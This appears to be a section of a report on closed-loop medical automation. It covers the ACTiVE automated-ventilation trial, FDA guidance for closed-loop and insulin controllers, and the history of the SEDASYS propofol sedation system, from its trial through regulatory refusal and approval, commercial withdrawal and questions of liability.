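If automation gives the same results as expert care, it could be valuable where experts are scarce. The Bottom Line suggests the results could favor automation in such places, but its claim that ACTiVE "establishes safety" goes too far.

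ACTiVE was designed to show that automation is better than conventional ventilation, so its failure to do so doesn't prove that the two are equal. The hazard ratio for death within 28 days was 1.04, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.25. If 36.5% of patients die with conventional ventilation, that range corresponds to roughly 32% to 43% with automation. A hospital willing to accept at most two extra deaths per 100 patients therefore can't use this trial to rule out a larger increase.

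Specialists also looked after both groups. They selected the patient's condition, corrected the carbon dioxide target against blood tests, took over when sensors failed and decided when to remove the tube. ACTiVE compared specialists with and without automation, so it did not test the comparison that matters to a unit with few specialists, which is how its own staff would do with and without the mode.

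The results there could be better than ACTiVE's because automation could help staff who seldom manage ventilators, who may choose breaths that are too large or overlook a patient who is ready to breathe without the ventilator. *Closed-Loop Versus Conventional Mechanical Ventilation in COVID-19 ARDS* argues that the mode lets inexperienced staff protect patients' lungs without exhaustive training. The study found that closed-loop ventilation needed fewer manual changes, but it didn't test inexperienced staff and wasn't a true randomized trial.

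The results could also be worse where doctors have less experience. With the earlier patient, whose exhaled carbon dioxide was 40 mmHg and blood level was 55, a specialist would check for a gap between the two. A less experienced doctor might see that the exhaled level was in the target range and that the automatic mode had raised no alarm, and leave the setting alone. Goossen and colleagues note that most trials took place in experienced centers, and call for safety studies elsewhere.

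A better trial for these hospitals would randomly assign whole units with few specialists to use INTELLiVENT-ASV or continue their usual care, since staff can't easily follow both approaches at once. It should measure deaths, time on the ventilator, nurses' total workload and how quickly staff notice a misleading sensor. It should also count every change to a target or limit, to show how much expert supervision the mode needs.

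## What do regulators require before a machine may dose a patient?

Before selling a closed-loop device in the United States, a company must convince the FDA that the device limits its own doses, fails safely and returns control to people who can handle it. The FDA mostly leaves the exact limits to the designer.

One of the FDA's hardest cases was SEDASYS, a machine that let nurses sedate patients with propofol without an anesthesiologist in the room. The agency refused to approve it in 2010, then approved it in 2013 on the condition that an anesthesia professional be on site. The maker stopped selling it in 2016.

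### Guidance for all closed loops, and a rule for insulin

FDA's 2023 guidance covers all closed-loop devices, but it isn't binding. It recommends that companies follow the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, or an equivalent method, when they develop a controller. The standard covers fallback modes, alarms, record keeping and disturbances such as a noisy sensor. It also defines performance measures, including how quickly a controller reaches its target and how far it overshoots. FDA asks each company to specify values of these measures for its own device.

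Insulin controllers must also meet a binding rule. Tandem asked FDA to classify Control-IQ in July 2019, and FDA did so that December, creating a new category for algorithms that command a separate pump. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts these algorithms in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Later companies can therefore get clearance by showing that their algorithm is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Without this classification, each new algorithm would start in class III, which has the most demanding review.

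| | 2023 guidance | Insulin controller rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Cap the dose, the total and the rate of change | Keep working safely when incoming data fall outside the specified range |
| Fallback | Let the user take over without obstruction | Keep treatment safe when devices lose contact, and when they reconnect |
| Alarms | Warn when delivery stays at its maximum without reaching the target | Record each alarm and whether the user acknowledged it |
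| Users | Test for overtrust and slow reactions | Show in a study that intended users can operate the device safely, and train them |

The insulin rule sets no maximum dose and doesn't prescribe a particular fallback. One way to comply is the Omnipod 5's Limited state. It gives no more than the programmed basal rate, according to Innolitics, a site that reproduces clearance documents. The rule also bars use of a device in children unless the company has evidence that it is safe for them, and the FDA can require companies to keep collecting data after launch.

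The FDA clears dosing algorithms while acknowledging that they can fail. When it authorized the first of these controllers, it warned that the system could calculate a wrong dose or lose contact with the pump, MobiHealthNews reported.

The framework looked much the same in early 2026. In February, FDA still listed the 2023 guidance as final. A new regulation on companies' quality systems took effect that month, but FDA considers its requirements substantially similar to the old ones. FDA continued to use the insulin rule, clearing a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025 (FDA (2025)) and Medtronic's software for preventing low glucose in February 2026 (FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026)).

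### Handing over, and testing whether people can take over

If an anesthesia controller loses its brain sensor and switches to a preset infusion rate, the screen should, under FDA's guidance, show why it switched, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received and how vital signs have changed. If the anesthesiologist then gives 30 mg of propofol by hand, the device should prompt for doses given in the meantime before automatic control resumes, because otherwise its cap on the total would leave out those 30 mg. Medtronic handles the same problem with insulin by telling users to keep automation off for a while after an injection.

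The FDA warns that users may accept a device's output without checking it, monitor the device less closely, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to make the decision themselves. If a device's instructions call for the user to notice danger and step in, the FDA wants test results showing that users do. Simulations may not be enough, since these errors are hard to predict before people use the device in practice. The FDA suggests that training include failures of the automation and of its alarms, so that users learn what it feels like to trust the machine too much.

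These are the right tests, and the published anesthesia trials didn't include them. FDA also recommends that devices log every mode change and the number of clinician interventions, a count that some of those trials left out.

The guidance doesn't recommend how to design clinical trials. For controllers that use machine learning, it mainly advises companies to describe the model and its training data and to discuss their plans with FDA.

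### How SEDASYS divided the work

Patients having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy (a camera passed down the throat) usually received either midazolam and an opioid, given by a nurse under the gastroenterologist's direction, or propofol, given by an anesthesia professional. Propofol wears off faster, but it can stop a patient's breathing, and its US label restricts its use to people trained in general anesthesia. SEDASYS was meant to let the gastroenterologist's own team give propofol.

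FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. The team chose an infusion rate. The machine calculated a starting dose, delivered it over three minutes and then ran the infusion at the chosen rate. It tracked oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was responsive by playing a sound and vibrating a handset until the patient pressed a button.

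| What the machine detected | What it did | What it left to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 96% | Raised oxygen flow from 2 to 8 liters a minute, or to 12 if saturation fell to 88% | Nothing |
| Early warning, such as saturation of 92% | Paused propofol, then resumed at a lower rate once the reading recovered | Checking the patient |
| Breathing stopped, or oxygen dangerously low | Stopped propofol | Treating the patient and restarting the drug |
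| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm but didn't change the dose | Finding the cause and deciding on the dose |

The doctor, rather than the machine, made the final decision because low blood pressure can come from a reflex during the procedure, and cutting the sedative may not help in that case.

SEDASYS could reduce or stop propofol by itself, but only a person could increase it, within limits set by the machine. It capped the first infusion rate at 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 5.25 mg a minute for a 70 kg patient. The team had to wait three minutes between increases, and the size of each increase was limited by the patient's responses on the handset.

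The limits on extra doses were much looser. If a patient seemed uncomfortable, the team could press a button for a bolus of 0.25 mg/kg (17.5 mg for the same patient) and press it again after 90 seconds. Boluses given every 90 seconds would add 11.7 mg a minute, more than twice the highest starting rate. The machine warned against a bolus when a patient had stopped breathing, but it didn't block one. Teams gave at least one bolus in 77% of colonoscopies in the main trial, and boluses supplied 27% of the propofol.

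### The 1,000-patient trial

The main trial ran at eight US centers in 2007 and randomly assigned 1,000 adults to SEDASYS or to midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

The main outcome combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. For example, 30 seconds at 87% would score 90.

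| | SEDASYS | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Stopped breathing for over 30 seconds, colonoscopy | 35% | 33% |
| Sedation deeper than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Recovery from sedation, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |

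The oxygen result was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two centers had much worse scores than the others in both groups, but the colonoscopy result persisted when they were excluded. No SEDASYS patient had a serious adverse event.

The better oxygen scores may have come more from the oxygen supply than from the dosing. Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, but SEDASYS quadrupled the oxygen flow as soon as saturation dropped below 96%, while staff in the other group had to give only a steady minimum of 2 liters a minute.

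The trial also changed both the drug and the way it was given, so propofol alone could explain the faster recovery. It had no group in which nurses gave propofol by hand, which would have isolated the machine's effect, and none in which anesthesiologists gave propofol, which would have tested whether SEDASYS could replace them.

### From refusal to approval

In May 2009, FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 2 to approve SEDASYS with conditions. They unanimously wanted one member of the team to only monitor the device and the patient's airway. They also wanted training in airway rescue and a study after launch. They voted 6 to 4 to exclude patients over 70, though FDA and the maker later agreed to limit use by patients' health instead of their age. The advisers liked the extra monitoring but worried about oversedation, the small number of centers and the reliance on oxygen readings rather than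 evidence of actual harm.

FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers (The Pink Sheet, *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*), and in 2010 it refused to approve SEDASYS. According to its summary, FDA was still concerned after the panel met that twelve SEDASYS patients had become more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five in the other group. FDA thought this made it unsafe to let more kinds of staff give propofol. The maker had proposed training to deal with the problem, but nobody had tested whether the training worked.

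The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) supported the refusal. It had objected to the lack of safety data and the limits of the device's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also said the device could neither prevent a patient from losing consciousness nor manage the consequences.

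Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery made the machine, appealed. A spokeswoman told Tsikitas that the refusal didn't mean FDA had found the system unsafe or ineffective (*FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*). The company pointed to its successful trial and the advisers' vote, and asked for a review by an independent committee.

The anesthesiologists had the stronger argument on rescue. SEDASYS could stop the propofol, but someone still had to open a blocked airway or push air into the lungs until the drug wore off. The five cases in the comparison group show that ordinary sedation carries this risk too, and with so few cases the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But a trial of 1,000 patients was also too small to rule out rare disasters.

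FDA approved SEDASYS on May 3, 2013, for adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. An anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available, and FDA expected the maker to write this into its contract with every hospital or clinic. The person giving the sedation could not take part in the procedure itself and had to complete training that included an online course and five simulated emergencies.

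The maker also had to run two further studies to help FDA decide whether to drop the requirement for an anesthesia professional. In the first, with 866 patients, a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm could keep the requirement in place. The second would enroll 7,430 patients to show that anesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one in 1,000. That rate would mean about seven rescues, so the study would fail with two or more.

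In Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), the trial's lead investigator, a paid consultant to the company, argued that the machine would match the skill of the sedation team to the needs of simpler cases. The ASA formed a committee to review the restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision, training and the new studies, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. Not all anesthesiologists opposed the device. A prominent Stanford anesthesiologist had chaired the panel that guided its development, according to KevinMD (2013), a commentary site for doctors.

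### Why did SEDASYS fail commercially?

Lin, La Selva and colleagues report that Virginia Mason in Seattle, the first US hospital to use SEDASYS routinely, used it for 2,677 colonoscopy patients between September 2014 and August 2015. Few other hospitals adopted it, and in March 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced that it was leaving the business.

The company told Gapinski (*Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*) that it wanted to invest in areas with higher growth. It had recently announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device division. This explains why it dropped a product that sold poorly, but doesn't explain the poor sales.

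Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame the design of SEDASYS. The machine could lower the dose but not raise it, and it worked too slowly for busy endoscopy units. It also left patients and doctors unsatisfied because the FDA allowed only moderate sedation. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned before the US launch, in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, that patients often need deep sedation.

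Doctors in the trial strongly preferred SEDASYS to midazolam and an opioid. Clinicians at Virginia Mason, making the same comparison, did too, according to Medical Xpress (2015). Doctors who were used to having an anesthesiologist keep patients deeply asleep with propofol would have found SEDASYS a step down, which would explain the complaint about satisfaction.

The complaint about speed is plausible for short procedures. In the maker's early studies, the average procedure took less than seven minutes, so a three-minute starting dose was a long wait. But faster recovery could make up for that wait. At Virginia Mason, patients recovered in an average of 27 minutes with SEDASYS and 33 minutes with the older drugs, according to *4 things to know about computer-assisted sedation* in Becker's ASC Review.

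**Cost and staffing.** Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) says SEDASYS could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200. That saving depended on not paying an anesthesia professional, but the FDA required one on site. A large hospital would already have one, but a small endoscopy clinic might have had to hire one. Goudra and colleagues thought the device might raise costs. A unit that already used midazolam and an opioid had no anesthesia bill to cut.

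Engadget attributes the slow adoption of Sedasys partly to a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), and Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* also describes strong resistance from anesthesiologists. They stood to lose paid work, which is a reason to treat their objections with some caution. But FDA and its advisers shared their main worry, oversedation, and Engadget says the society backed down once the device was limited to routine procedures. Neither outlet reports how many hospitals the campaign deterred.

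The most convincing explanation combines the first two. A clinic had to keep an anesthesia professional nearby, but SEDASYS couldn't provide the deep sedation that this professional could. The evidence is mostly expert opinion and press reports, because no source surveyed the hospitals that chose not to buy the machine.

The idea of having nurses give propofol lasted longer than the SEDASYS machine. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva et al., 2021) describes a method for giving the drug without anesthesia staff, adapted from the SEDASYS protocol. Some of what Virginia Mason valued may have been the new division of labor, more than the algorithm.

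### Replacing a specialist or assisting one

Regulators ask for much more evidence when a device replaces a specialist than when a specialist supervises it. Japan accepted a trial of AsisTIVA in which 60 patients received automated anesthesia. An anesthesiologist would stay with every patient and could take over if the software failed. For SEDASYS, the FDA wanted evidence from thousands of patients that a nurse and a gastroenterologist could manage without an anesthesiologist.

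The study sizes differ because a specialist both adjusts the dose and rescues patients who stop breathing. A small trial can show whether a machine adjusts the dose well, since that happens in every case. Patients rarely stop breathing, so it takes a very large study to show that a less specialized team can be trusted to rescue them. The FDA wrote that it remained to be seen whether a course and simulations could substitute for an anesthesia resident's hands-on experience.

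A company that automates only the first job still needs someone for the second. With SEDASYS, the specialist moved from the bedside to elsewhere in the building, so much of the cost remained and the specialist had less warning of trouble. A hospital that tried to replace intensive care specialists with automated ventilation would face the same problem.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

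These FDA documents assign duties to manufacturers and users, but none of them settles who is legally liable if a patient is harmed after a user follows or overrides a closed-loop device.

In its guidance, FDA tells manufacturers to include "reasonable, foreseeable misuse" in their risk analysis. Entering carbohydrate that nobody will eat surely qualifies, since MiniMed already warns against it. A manufacturer that follows the guidance therefore can't treat every false meal entry as purely the user's fault. It should consider why people make false entries and whether a better design would prevent them.

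A manufacturer can still have duties when users don't follow the instructions. In 2015, some SEDASYS control units deteriorated because users disinfected them in ways the instructions didn't include. The maker still had to warn every customer, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a record kept by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

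FDA also wants the instructions for a closed-loop device to explain the user's responsibilities and how to respond to each alarm. With SEDASYS, the team member in charge of sedation had to watch the patient even while the machine was adjusting the drug, and had to respond if the patient stopped breathing, even when following the machine. The machine could allow a bolus during an alarm, but that did not mean the bolus was appropriate.

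Responsibility is harder to trace when several companies supply one system. The twiist pump, for example, comes from Sequel, but its algorithm began at Tidepool, and another company makes the sensor. The FDA's insulin rule requires a plan for which company will handle complaints, investigate failures and report injuries. The rule also requires the controller to record its commands, the pump's confirmations, alarms, acknowledgments and lost connections.

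These records can show whether the algorithm ordered a dose, whether the pump confirmed it and whether the user acknowledged a warning. They usually can't show why a user overrode the device, so letting users record a reason would help investigators judge the decision fairly.
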